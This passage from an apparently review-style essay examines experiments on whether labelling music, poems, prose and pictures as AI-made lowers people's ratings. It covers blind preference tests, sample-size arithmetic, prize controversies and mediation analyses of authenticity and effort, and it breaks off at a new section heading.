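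That conclusion is too strong. The adjusted gap is two-thirds of the original one, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.43, so a sizeable label effect remains possible. The researchers also measured attitudes at the end, after one group had listened to 18 tracks labelled as AI. If listening to them changed people's attitudes to AI, adjusting for those attitudes would remove part of the label's effect.

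A predictor of ratings is different from a moderator, which changes the size of the label's effect. In this experiment, people who thought well of AI gave higher ratings in all three groups, even when they believed they were hearing soundtracks. This may be because some people are more open to both new technology and new music, or because they give high marks on any questionnaire. Stammer and colleagues report that attitude did not change the gaps between groups, although the p-values they print beside this statement would mean the opposite and are presumably a misprint. In the piano experiment, by contrast, Giombini and colleagues found that attitude to AI did change the size of the penalty.

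Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri found that opinions about AI in music did not predict which pieces people preferred, but their analysis combined all three groups. Someone who opposes AI would likely avoid Suno's piece when it is labeled correctly and choose it when it is labeled falsely. These choices could cancel out in the combined data, even if opinions strongly affected preferences within each group.

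If attitudes toward AI matter, the penalty should change as they do. Most people Friedrichsen and colleagues surveyed in 2018 and 2021 were not averse to AI music. Net interest in AI music fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025, with an especially notable drop among young listeners, according to The Public's Radio's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms but listeners like it less*. The null results of 2016 and 2021 may partly reflect a time when people saw a composing computer as a curiosity and few saw it as a threat to musicians. That can't explain the more recent result with students in Singapore. As the previous section described, the penalty for visual art also varies with the viewer's age and the picture's style.

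### Experts and traditional musicians

It is unclear whether musical training weakens the label's effect, by focusing listeners on the sound, or strengthens it, by making them more protective of their craft. Tubadji and colleagues found music experts more critical of AI pieces than other listeners were. In Tigre Moura and Maw's work, professionals responded with less feeling than casual listeners. Musical expertise made no difference to the penalty in the piano experiment, and musical competence did not predict ratings in Stammer and colleagues' experiment. However, Stammer and colleagues' sample included only eight professional musicians, so it provides little evidence about experts.

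Belonging to a tradition may matter more than general skill. Déguernel and colleagues (2022) found signs that people who play Irish folk music are biased against tunes they believe to be by AI. The players associated AI with repetition, rigid structure and odd melodic turns, and people with variation, ornament and tunes that suit the instrument. However, the study compared players' liking for a tune with their belief that AI wrote it, and some players may have decided that a machine wrote a tune because they disliked it.

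The researchers Bob Sturm and Oded Ben-Tal tried the opposite deception with the same music. They trained a program on more than 23,000 transcriptions of traditional tunes and hired professional musicians to record an album of its output. They then sent the CD to critics in the US and Europe with a sleeve note crediting the tunes to an invented family, the Ó Conaills. IET's *Can AI be music to our ears?* reports that the album received almost universal praise. This shows that experienced listeners can enjoy such tunes when they are credited to humans. It does not measure the label's effect, because no critics reviewed the album with its true origin disclosed.

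### Does the penalty fall equally on all authors?

The effect of a label may also depend on the human author named beside it. Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, tested this with a human-written news article about health. They varied the supposed author's race (Asian, Black or white) and gender (man, woman or non-binary) through a photograph and biography. Half of the versions also carried a notice that AI tools had assisted with the article. Each of the 1,970 participants saw one of the 18 versions and rated its trustworthiness, comprehensiveness and quality, and how likely they were to share it.

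The notice lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and the penalty did not vary reliably with the author's race or gender. But as in Raj and colleagues' tests of remedies, comparing two penalties takes far more people than measuring one. Only about 330 people saw each combination of race and notice, so the penalty could have been twice as large for one group of authors as for another without the experiment detecting it. The article was also journalism, and readers may have different expectations of a poet.

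Cheong and colleagues had two language models score the same 18 versions. Both gave lower scores when the notice appeared. Without it, GPT-4o-mini rated Black authors 0.14 points above Asian ones, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rated women 0.13 points above men. These preferences largely disappeared when the notice was present, so disclosing AI use lowered the favoured authors' scores more than the others'. Human readers showed no such pattern.

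### What a null result with 86 listeners can exclude

Differences in sample size explain some of the conflict between studies. Suppose that in Tigre Moura and Maw's experiment, 43 people heard that AI had composed the songs and 43 that a person had. Suppose also that they rated them on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, a typical figure in Raj and colleagues' experiments on writing. The margin of error on the difference between the two averages is then:

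1.96 × 1.4 × √(1/43 + 1/43) ≈ 0.59 points

If the two averages had been exactly equal, the true penalty could have been anything up to about 0.6 points. A null result like this makes a full-point penalty very unlikely, but it does not exclude the penalty of about 0.33 points that Raj and colleagues found for writing, or a novelty premium of the same size.

The experiment would have had only about a 15% chance of detecting a penalty of 0.2 standard deviations. The true penalty would have had to be three times as large, about 0.85 points, for an 80% chance. If ten teams each ran an experiment of this size and the true penalty were 0.2 standard deviations for every kind of music, only one or two would find it. Reviewers might then look for a moderator to explain a disagreement that was due only to chance.

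Wu and Holmes saw this in their own work. Before their experiment with 300 people, they ran two smaller ones that described the supposed composer in more detail. The results pointed in the same direction but were mostly not significant, which they attributed to having too few listeners or pieces.

### One label or both, and labels that people miss

A study gets more precision from the same number of people if each person rates work under both labels. Each listener's ratings are then compared with their own, so it doesn't matter that some people give high marks to everything. If people's ratings under the two labels have a correlation of 0.5, 64 people who hear both labels give as much precision as 256 who each hear one. The null result for liking among the 64 students in Singapore is therefore stronger evidence than the sample size suggests.

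The drawback, as with Bellaiche and colleagues' paintings, is that participants may guess the study's purpose. In a pilot, Cheong and colleagues had each person read several articles by different authors, and participants quickly realised they were being tested for bias. Such participants may raise their ratings to seem fair, or lower them to please the researchers. Chia and colleagues began with 90 students and dropped 26, some for guessing the purpose and others for not paying attention. Dropping those who guess avoids this problem but may skew the sample, since people with strong views about AI might be the most likely to notice.

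An experiment can also find a small effect because people overlook the label. In Cheong and colleagues' main experiment, 78.8% of readers correctly recalled whether their article had an AI notice, but some of them must have guessed. If half of the readers who missed whether there was a notice guessed correctly, about 42% had missed it. A notice that lowered ratings by 0.25 points among readers who saw it would then lower the average among everyone given it by only 0.14 points.

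Wu and Holmes displayed the composer in the middle of the screen while each clip played, but a listener on a streaming service may have to look for that information. Spotify began testing AI disclosures in its song credits in April 2026 and relies on record labels and distributors to declare AI use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*.

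## What do people prefer when they are not told who made the work?

When readers aren't told who wrote a short text, most like AI writing at least as much as human writing. Trained writers are more critical. In the best experiment on this, they preferred human prose when the language model was given only a prompt, but leaned towards the AI's prose when researchers had trained the model on the books of the author it was imitating. Blind comparisons like these measure the content difference, and the results depend heavily on which readers and works the researchers choose.

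### Poems, excerpts and very short stories

In 2024, the philosophers Brian Porter and Edouard Machery tested ChatGPT-3.5 against famous poets. In their first experiment, 1,634 people each read five poems by one poet and five that ChatGPT had written in that poet's style, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Readers identified the author correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

In the second experiment, people rated ten poems on fourteen qualities. Five of the poems were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky, and ChatGPT wrote the rest in the styles of five other poets. Chen and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, report that the 230 readers who were not told who wrote the poems gave the AI poems 5.30 out of 7 for how good they were and the human poems 4.18. This 1.12-point gap is more than three times the label effect that Raj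 and colleagues found for short texts.

Porter and Machery suspected that the AI poems did well because they were simple. Untrained readers can follow a plain poem at once, and may mistake Eliot's difficulty for incoherence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized the poems in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). He and the readers may both be right, since a banal poem can be pleasant to read.

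Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran a harder test with two kinds of judge. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading US master's programmes in creative writing, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 admired authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Kazuo Ishiguro. For each passage, the writers had twenty samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a summary of what should happen. They earned $75 a passage and had no deadline.

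The researchers gave the same material to three models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors by continuing its training on that author's complete books. The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college graduates recruited online compared pairs of passages. In some comparisons, they chose the better-written passage. In others, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the closer match in style.

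| Judges | Question | Prompted AI chosen | Fine-tuned AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers | Closer in style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Closer in style | 51% | 80% |

The percentages for the prompted models are converted from odds ratios, which make the preference look larger. When trained writers judged the quality of prompted AI writing, the odds ratio was 0.13, and the paper describes such figures as six- to eight-fold preferences for human work. That ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human passage. With only two passages to choose from, the second odds are the reciprocal of the first, so the ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the AI passage. Those odds are √0.13 ≈ 0.36, or about 27 choices of the AI passage in every 100.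 The trained writers clearly preferred human prose, by a little under three to one.

Fine-tuning shifted their judgments of quality only modestly, to 58%, and their judgments of style much more. The human writers were also at a disadvantage, because they were imitating another author's voice after reading twenty samples, while the fine-tuned model had processed everything that author had published. The result is weak evidence of how the same writers would do with their own stories. It also rests on only 30 AI passages, one per author, each paired with three human passages.

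The general readers' taste for AI prose fits what Sears and Weisberg found with whole short stories, but these readers agreed with each other very little. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 for the quality of the prompted passages, while the trained writers scored 0.41. A 57% share among the general readers therefore doesn't mean that most of them judged the same passages to be better.

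Two other tests support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. In August 2025, the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on the theme of a demon in *So ... is AI writing any good?* (Lawrence, 2025). ChatGPT, running GPT-5, wrote four, and Lawrence, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Miles Cameron wrote the others. Visitors to his blog guessed whether each story was by AI and rated it from one to five stars.

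In *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, Lawrence reports that the AI stories had a higher average rating than the human ones, and that an AI story was rated highest. The crowd identified the origin of three stories correctly, got three wrong and could not decide on two. Lawrence warned that the test was not rigorous and that his colleagues write long novels, not very short stories. The number of votes also fell from about 3,000 on the origin of the first story to 1,129 on the rating of the last, so different groups rated different stories. With only four stories on each side, one weak story could determine which side had the higher average.

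In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026), 20 people read two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by Alberto Moravia, a celebrated Italian novelist. The AI stories got slightly higher ratings and readers chose them as favourites more often. But two of the three stories were by AI, so if all 20 readers had chosen at random, about 13 would have picked an AI story, and anything from 9 to 17 would be unremarkable. The sample is too small to show much either way.

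### Guessing who made a picture

The largest record of people's guesses about unlabelled work comes from the AI Art Turing Test, which Scott Alexander ran on his blog in the autumn of 2024. He showed 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked readers which ones a human had made. The median score was 60%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*

Respondents relied heavily on style, although Alexander had warned them not to. If the mix of human and AI pictures had been even, they would have called 75% of the nineteenth-century ones human and only 31% of the digital ones. Most of them judged every Impressionist picture in the test to be human work except a village scene by Gauguin, which was the only one made by a human.

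At the end, respondents named their favourite picture. The two most popular were both by AI, but the overall preference for AI pictures was slight. Chen and colleagues calculate that AI pictures made up 55.6% of the favourites and 52.2% of the other pictures that the same people judged.

Chen and colleagues focused more on who people believed had made their favourites. Of the 11,123 people who took the test, 9,152 named a favourite and judged who made it. They called their favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for everyone else judging the same pictures.

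Some people call nearly everything human, and some pictures look human to nearly everyone, so the researchers adjusted for both:

judged human = person's tendency + picture's appearance + β × favourite

Here "favourite" is 1 if the picture is the person's favourite and 0 otherwise, and β is the extra chance of a "human" verdict when the picture is the favourite. The estimate of β is 22.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 21.3 to 22.9). For example, if a person calls half of all pictures human, and a landscape's share of "human" votes is ten percentage points above the average picture's, the model gives a 60% chance that this person will call the landscape human if it is not their favourite, and 82% if it is.

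People who counted a picture among their favourites were more likely than everyone else to judge it human-made. This was true of all 50 pictures, with gaps of 5.3 to 38.1 percentage points. The gap was nearly the same for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) and human-made ones (22.4), so it can't come simply from people recognising good human work. Even an AI picture of a ruined gateway, which few people mistook for human work, was judged human-made by 22% of those who favoured it and 9% of everyone else.

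Respondents also rated AI art from 1 to 5 on artistic grounds alone. The comparison below is between those with the lowest and highest opinions of it.

| | Most hostile to AI art | Most favourable |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,106 | 1,270 |
| Chose an AI-made favourite | 47% | 60% |
| Believed that their AI-made favourite was human-made | 80% | 56% |
| Other respondents who thought those AI favourites human-made | 54% | 38% |
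| Chose an AI-made favourite and believed it human-made | 37% | 34% |

Because 52% of the pictures were by AI, a person choosing at random would pick an AI favourite 52% of the time. The most hostile group did so only five percentage points less often. They also identified 63.9% of the pictures correctly, the best score of the five opinion groups. When they chose an AI picture as their favourite, it tended to be one that other people also took for human. They were 8.9 percentage points more likely than the most favourable group to believe that the same picture was human-made.

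Alexander had thrown out AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands and avoided the familiar look of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Someone who hates AI art because of the dull pictures that fill their search results can like these carefully chosen exceptions without being a hypocrite.

### Four explanations for the link between liking and guessing

Chen and colleagues offer four accounts of why people credit their favourites to humans, and more than one may be true.

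A person who suspects that a human made a picture may enjoy it more, just as a human label raises ratings. If so, the link should be strongest among people who care most about human authorship. It was 24.8 points among those most hostile to AI art and 16.6 among those most favourable. In Porter and Machery's poetry study, readers who were not told who wrote the poems rated a poem 0.89 points higher when they believed that a person had written it. Telling other readers that a named poet, not an AI program, had written the poems raised ratings by 0.81 points.

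People may treat their enjoyment of a work as evidence that a human made it, reasoning that only a mind with feelings could have moved them. If so, liking a work should go with guessing "human" even among people who have nothing against AI, and it did. The same link appeared among readers of poems, who rated each poem before guessing whether a human wrote it. Each extra point in a poem's quality rating went with an 11.5-point higher chance of a "human" guess. A few respondents gave reasons of this kind, such as that a picture "seems to have artistic vision". But only 1.7% of the explanations written about pictures mentioned beauty, emotion or similar merits, while 13.9% mentioned technical signs such as malformed hands.

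**Something in the work may raise both judgments.** A viewer who recognises a famous painting might both love it and know that a human made it. But the 4,704 people who had seen none of the pictures before showed the same link, at 22.6 points, so recognition is an unlikely cause. A vaguer impression, such as a sense that the artist meant something, could still raise both judgments, and an AI picture can give that impression too.

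People like their answers to agree, so a respondent who dislikes AI may feel more comfortable naming a picture as a favourite after calling it human. In an earlier laboratory experiment, Chamberlain and colleagues had 65 people rate images and guess their origin, and randomly varied which they did first. The order made no difference, but that doesn't rule out a desire for consistency, since people can adjust their second answer to fit the first in either order.

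The data can't separate these accounts because nobody varied how much a person liked a work while keeping everything else fixed. Alexander's respondents guessed before they named a favourite, and the poetry readers rated before they guessed. The order of the questions is weak evidence, though, because a reader can suspect who wrote a poem from its first line, long before being asked.

Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could help show whether viewers use their pleasure in a picture as evidence of who made it, or whether their belief about who made it drives their enjoyment. Psychologists have found that a good mood makes people more satisfied with their lives, unless someone points out what caused the mood. Researchers could similarly remind viewers of some incidental reason for their pleasure and then ask who made the picture. The reminder should weaken the link between pleasure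 and belief if viewers use their pleasure as evidence, but change little if belief drives enjoyment.

Their evidence is also limited because the respondents were readers of one blog, the pictures were deliberately difficult, and the researchers did not preregister the analysis. With more than 9,000 people, the link is certainly real for these pictures, but its size could differ for the images people scroll past every day.

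### Does guessing explain why AI work does well?

In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Max Read argues that many blind tests don't measure preference. He thinks people want to prefer human writing, so they guess from the style which text is human and then favour that one. On this view, AI writing wins because readers wrongly associate smooth prose with people.

The poetry data allow a rough check of whether readers preferred the AI poems because they mistook them for human work. Readers who weren't told who wrote the poems called 61% of the AI poems human and 55% of the human ones. If believing in a human author adds 0.89 points to a poem's rating, that difference of 6 percentage points would give the AI poems an advantage of about 0.06 × 0.89 ≈ 0.05 points. Their actual lead was 1.12. A yes-or-no guess doesn't measure how strongly a reader suspected that a poem was AI-made, but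 that can hardly explain a lead about twenty times as large, so these readers seem to have simply liked the AI poems more.

Read's argument may fit closer contests better. Lawrence asked visitors whether AI had written each story and, in the next line, how good it was. A reader who had just voted "AI" might well have rated the story one star lower because of it.

Guesses about who made a work can shift people's preferences in the opposite direction from its content. Grassini and Koivisto showed 201 people 40 images, half of them made by AI. In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, they report that people could not tell the two kinds apart and liked the AI images more on average. Yet the more strongly people believed an image was by AI, the less they liked it.

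### Human work that people take for AI

If people assume that humans made the work they like, they will sometimes mistake human work that they dislike or don't understand for AI work. In Alexander's test, 60% of respondents thought that AI had made *The Apotheosis of Homer*, which Ingres painted in 1827. The temple in the picture has Greek lettering that looks like garbled English, and image generators are known for garbling text. Some people also protested that the anatomy in Savoldo's 1515 painting of the dead Christ was too poor for a human artist.

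In Lawrence's 2025 experiment, a sizeable majority of voters decided that AI had written Janny Wurts's story. Commenters took hers to be the first of the eight, a folk tale in ornate, old-fashioned prose about islanders who build a bridge. One reader, after learning that a person had written that story, still called it seriously bad and "bad in the way that I typically associate with AI". Another asked whether the author had been imitating a machine, and Lawrence replied that she had not. Wurts has written in an elaborate style for decades, and readers were now treating that style as a sign of AI writing.

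Wurts lost only some votes, but the consequences in publishing can be much greater. Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* in March 2026 after somebody flagged it as about 78% AI-generated, according to *StoryScope* (2026), which calls it the first commercially published novel to be cancelled over such allegations. The public evidence does not settle how much of the book a person wrote, so this is not a proven case of human work condemned by mistake. But it shows that a publisher may act on a suspicion about authorship after accepting a book on other grounds.

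Pangram, the detection program that Chakrabarty and colleagues used, was more reliable than readers at recognizing human work. It did not wrongly flag any of the 150 human passages in their experiment. It caught 97% of the passages by prompted models but only 3% of those by fine-tuned ones, so a clean result from such a program is weak evidence that AI was not involved. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but these were short passages by trained writers, and the program might still wrongly flag an entire novel by someone with unusual writing habits.

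### Two pictures that won prizes

Competitions sometimes act as a rough version of the label experiment, when judges give a picture a prize and later learn more about its maker. Two such cases are well known.

In August 2022, Jason Allen won first place in the digital art category at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he had made with the image generator Midjourney and entered as "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney". A spokeswoman for the state's agriculture department told the New York Times that the two judges did not know Midjourney was an AI program, but that when they found out, both told her they would have given Allen the prize anyway. Many artists on social media angrily accused him of cheating, but the fair let the award stand.

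To test the competition, the German photographer Boris Eldagsen entered an image he had generated with DALL-E in the 2023 Sony World Photography Awards. He said he entered "as a cheeky monkey", in a statement quoted by DW. The image, *Pseudomnesia: The Electrician*, won the creative category. The award's website called it "a haunting black-and-white portrait of two women from different generations", according to Silicon Republic's *Artist refuses photography award after revealing photo was made by AI* (2023).

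Eldagsen and the organisers disagree about whether he misled them. According to Falmouth University's *Boris Eldagsen on AI generated images* (2023), Eldagsen says that when the organisers told him in mid-February that they had selected him, he immediately explained how he had made the image and said they could disqualify him. They announced him as the winner in March, and he publicly refused the prize in April. According to Orato's *Award-winning photographer Boris Eldagsen refused the Sony World Photography Award* (2024), the organisers replied that the category was open to experimental approaches and that he had deliberately misled them, and they broke off the dialogue.

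If Eldagsen's account is right, the organisers did not change their opinion of the picture when they learned that AI was involved, but were soured by his public refusal of the award. If the organisers' account is right, they had not fully understood what they were rewarding. Neither account shows that anyone came to think less of the image itself. Eldagsen's own objection was that AI images and photographs are different things and should not compete for the same award.

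Allen's judges come closer to a real test, because they considered the same picture before and after they understood the label. But they were answering a hypothetical question about a decision they had already made in public, and few people like to admit they chose wrongly. The anger came mostly from people who had never judged the picture blind. These cases don't show how much a known AI origin would have hurt either entry's chances, since nobody ran the same competition with judges who were told at the start.

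### Why blind preference is not the same as quality

Readers who choose between two passages in a few seconds may be choosing the one that is easier to read. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examined the reasons that 28 trained writers and 131 lay judges gave for their choices. Lay judges often praised a passage for flowing well or being "easier to follow". One read an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for very long sentences, and asked, "Why are the sentences so unbearably long in Excerpt1?" The trained writers wrote more about the narrator's point of view, how images conveyed a theme, and whether the emotion felt earned.

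Ease of reading influenced at least one of the writers too. Weeks later, the researchers told 21 of them which of the passages they had chosen were AI-made. One admitted looking mainly for readability and worried about having passed over something more original. Readability is a reasonable standard, since clear prose is a virtue in most writing. But someone who values difficulty or surprise in literature will not accept a vote that favors easy reading as a measure of quality.

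Chatbots also have an advantage in side-by-side quizzes because, unlike human novelists, they are trained on a similar task. Developers commonly show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train the model to produce the kind of answer people choose. Read points out that a side-by-side quiz repeats this exercise almost exactly.

The New York Times ran a blind quiz in March 2026. Readers compared passages by five celebrated writers with versions by Claude Opus 4.5, which had been shown each original and told to write its own. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that more than 86,000 people took part and 54% preferred the AI text. The split varied widely between pairs, according to *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*.

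| Human passage | Chose the human text | Chose Claude's |
|---|---|---|
| Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 50% | 50% |
| Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 51% | 49% |
| Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 35% | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 56% | 44% |
| Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | 52% | 48% |

Claude's shares here average 51%, so the 54% probably comes from a count at a different time. Without the Sagan pair, which is popular science, the average falls to 48%, below half. A different choice of five books could therefore have reversed the result.

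FlowingData (2026) points out that the quiz texts were too short to need sustained coherence, where human writers would probably still do better. A sentence from *Wolf Hall* draws much of its force from what the reader already knows about Thomas Cromwell, and a quiz removes that context. Lawrence describes reading an AI-written book that was awful as a whole, although no single page was terrible. Paramveer Dhillon, one of the researchers on the fine-tuning experiment, expects a model to carry an author's voice into longer work sooner than it can write a strong novel without guidance, according to the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it*. None of these blind tests used whole books, so they don't show whether newer models have closed that gap.

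Pictures raise a similar difficulty. Frank Lantz, in *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, agrees with an earlier essay by Read that Alexander's test measured reactions to image files with all context removed, which is different from looking at art. A Basquiat skull loses its scale and surface on a phone, while an image generated for a screen loses much less.

Finally, the results depend on how researchers choose the works. If the quality of a generator's pictures follows a bell curve, the best of ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Alexander picked strong examples on both sides, so his test compares good AI pictures with good human ones and reveals little about the typical output of either. Haverals and Martin used GPT-4's first attempts, so their results better reflect what the model usually produces. Neither choice is wrong, but headlines that "people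 prefer AI art" usually don't mention which one the researchers made.

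## Why does believing that a machine made a work lower its rating?

Since the work doesn't change, an AI penalty must come from something people believe or feel about the maker. Chen and colleagues list three explanations that recur in the literature: people value the effort behind a work, its connection to a real maker, and the thoughts and feelings they attribute to a human mind. Other researchers suspect that people are defending the idea that only humans can create, that an AI label makes them read less generously, or that they object to AI on moral grounds.

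All of these explanations predict an AI penalty, so another experiment that finds a penalty can't distinguish between them. The useful evidence comes from tests where the explanations predict different results.

### Contact with a mind

People may value art partly because it connects them with its creator. Dillion, Hester and colleagues (2026), in *The Psychology of Artistic Authenticity*, use the term "revealed mind" for the degree to which a work seems to carry its creator's experiences, emotions and intentions. Across six studies, they found that people see art as more authentic when it appears to reveal a mind. On this view, a technically impressive AI picture feels inauthentic because viewers don't think it expresses anyone's experiences.

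Dillion and colleagues argue that revealed mind explains cases that other theories of authenticity can't. If an authentic work had to be a unique original, only one version of Edvard Munch's *The Sick Child* could qualify, but he painted it several times, returning to the same grief, and people don't consider the later versions fakes. The theory that the artist must have touched the object can't explain Sol LeWitt's wall drawings, which museum staff and other participants draw from his written instructions. People still treat them as authentic because the idea is his.

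The LeWitt example also makes it harder to say what the theory predicts about AI. Like LeWitt, someone who writes a prompt for an image generator supplies an idea but does not carry it out. Whether the picture seems authentic should depend on how much of the person viewers can see in it, and a viewer who reads only "AI-generated" learns little about what that person contributed.

If people rate AI work lower because they value contact with a mind, the penalty should be larger for personal writing, and smaller when a human shares the credit or the AI seems more like a person. The evidence for the first prediction is weak. In *Art-ificial Intelligence*, the extra penalty for first-person poems was statistically reliable for enjoyment but not for creativity or quality, and later experiments by the same team found little support for an extra penalty. In that team's experiments, neither adding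 a human co-author nor making the AI seem more human reliably reduced the penalty.

People also attribute some feelings to machines. In an experiment described by PsyPost (2023), viewers often thought the creator of an AI-made picture had meant to convey emotions, though they denied this most often when a picture was correctly labelled as computer-made. An AI label may weaken, but not remove, the impression that a mind made the work.

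The main evidence that lower perceived authenticity causes the lower ratings, rather than just accompanying them, is statistical. Raj and colleagues report that perceived authenticity "mediated" the penalty in their sixteen experiments.

### How a mediation analysis works

A mediator is a belief or feeling through which a label is thought to change a rating. A mediation analysis estimates how much of the label's effect passes through the mediator. Suppose 200 people read the same poem, half believing a person wrote it and half believing AI did, and all rate its authenticity and quality from 1 to 7.

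| | Human label | AI label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average authenticity | 5.0 | 4.2 | −0.8 |
| Average quality | 5.0 | 4.6 | −0.4 |

The label's total effect on quality is −0.4. Its effect on the mediator, usually called *a*, is −0.8. The researcher then compares readers who saw the same label and finds that each extra point of authenticity goes with 0.4 extra points of quality. This link is called *b*. The total effect splits into two parts:

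total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

−0.40 = −0.08 + (−0.80 × 0.40)

The indirect effect, a × b, is −0.32, so the researcher would report that authenticity accounts for 80% of the penalty. In the sixteen experiments, according to Novamag, the indirect effect through authenticity was −0.292 out of a total effect of −0.327. The direct effect was −0.034, too small to distinguish from zero. Statistically, authenticity therefore accounts for about 89% of the penalty.

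Readers' sense of a work's authenticity may not cause any of the drop in its quality rating. The researchers assigned labels at random, so the label did cause the changes in both authenticity and quality. But they didn't randomly assign how authentic the work seemed to readers. The link between authenticity and quality is only a correlation among people who saw the same label, and it could have other causes.

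Suppose that authenticity has no influence on quality ratings. The AI label annoys readers, which lowers their overall liking for the poem by 0.4 points, and they report that liking as their quality rating. They have no separate opinion about authenticity, so when asked to rate it, they report their liking again with some random error. If the variance of the error is a quarter of the variance of the liking, then among people who saw the same label, each extra point of authenticity goes with 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 extra points of quality. The label lowered authenticity ratings by 0.4, so the indirect effect is −0.4 × 0.8 = −0.32 and the direct effect is −0.08. The analysis gives the same result as before, even though authenticity had no influence here.

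The problem is worse when the mediator and the outcome are nearly the same idea. Jessica Carson, Paul Hanel and Wijnand Van Tilburg asked 651 people in the US and UK to think of something they had made alone and something they had made with AI, and to rate how far each "contains love". SmarterArticles' *AI Helped You Make It* (2026) reports average ratings of 5.60 out of 7 for the work made alone and 3.92 for the work made with AI. Perceived love explained about 55% of the gap in how authentic the two works felt, while effort, uniqueness, quality and value did not explain it. But people who give a work a high rating for "contains love" will probably also give it a high rating for "is authentic", because the phrases are close in meaning. The participants were also judging their own work, and they may have used AI for the projects they cared about least.

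Researchers can show that an effect works through a mediator only by changing the mediator itself and checking whether the rating changes. Some experiments on effort do this.

### Effort

Psychologists call the habit of judging quality by apparent labour the effort heuristic. In a 2004 study, Justin Kruger and colleagues told some people that a poem had taken 18 hours to write and others that it had taken 4. The first group rated it higher and thought a magazine would pay more for it. The study found the same pattern with two paintings, said to have taken 4 or 26 hours, and with a piece of medieval armour, said to have taken 15 or 110 hours. The effect on the armour was stronger when people saw a blurry image, so effort seems to matter more when quality is hard to see.

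If a machine writes a story in seconds, the heuristic predicts a lower rating. Many people say they think this way. In the *Struggle Premium* (2026) survey, 51.5% agreed that perfect outputs without a visible process feel less meaningful. But people are not always right about why they like things, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

The evidence for the original finding is also mixed. Ignazio Ziano and colleagues repeated two of Kruger's experiments in 2023. They found the effect for paintings but not for the poem, and a revised second attempt with the poem gave mixed results, according to FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. This makes it harder to use the effort heuristic to explain why people rate writing lower when they believe AI made it.

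Other experiments suggest that effort can fail to raise a work's rating, or even lower it. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) prompted some people to think that good art takes effort and others that it takes talent. This affected what people concluded from information about effort. Someone who thinks that talent makes good art may take long hours as a sign that the artist struggled. In *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had undergraduates rate twenty everyday drawings described as high or low in effort, and reported an "effort-derogation effect".

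The most direct test of the effort explanation with AI writing is the story experiment by Todasco and Cesare. Readers rated a story and guessed how long its author had spent on it. The typical guess was 148 minutes under the human name, 75 minutes with no author line and 6 minutes under Claude's name. Replacing the human name with Claude's cut perceived effort by a factor of more than twenty, compared with 4.5 in Kruger's poem experiment, but did not reliably lower ratings. If perceived effort strongly influenced ratings, the effect should have been easy to see even in a small sample.

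Readers who guessed longer times did enjoy the story more, even among those who believed that Claude wrote it (a correlation of 0.37). Todasco and Cesare ran a mediation analysis on this link, and its results show how strange such analyses can be. For one of the two stories, *The Endless Summer*, they compared the AI and human labels:

indirect effect through guessed time = −2.476 × 0.401 ≈ −0.99

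direct effect = +1.11

total effect ≈ +0.11

Taken at face value, the results imply that the AI label lowered the story's rating by a full point by making the story seem effortless, and that something else about the label raised the rating by the same amount. It is hard to think why people would enjoy a story a whole point more because Claude wrote it.

A simpler explanation is that people who enjoy a story guess that it took longer to write. The analysis compares readers who guessed the same writing time, such as an hour, under different labels. A reader who thinks Claude needed an hour is probably unusually impressed by the story, because most readers guessed a few minutes. A reader who thinks J. Taylor needed only an hour is probably a little unimpressed. Comparing these two readers makes the AI label seem to raise ratings, even if it has no effect.

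Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Will people embrace AI art?*, varied how much effort an AI appeared to put into its work. They showed 60 students in Shanghai 78 paintings, all made by AI, and credited them to human artists, an ordinary AI or a program called SuperPainter. They told the students that a company had spent four years and 500 million yuan developing SuperPainter, and that it took 30 to 40 minutes to make each picture. The students ranked SuperPainter between the humans and the ordinary AI for effort. They also rated its pictures above the ordinary AI's for creativity, beauty and refinement, though they did not like them significantly more. The pictures credited to humans scored highest on every measure.

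SuperPainter was also described as newer and far more expensive than other programs, and people may expect such a program to paint better. A fairer test would compare a slow, cheap program with a fast, expensive one.

### Defending human uniqueness

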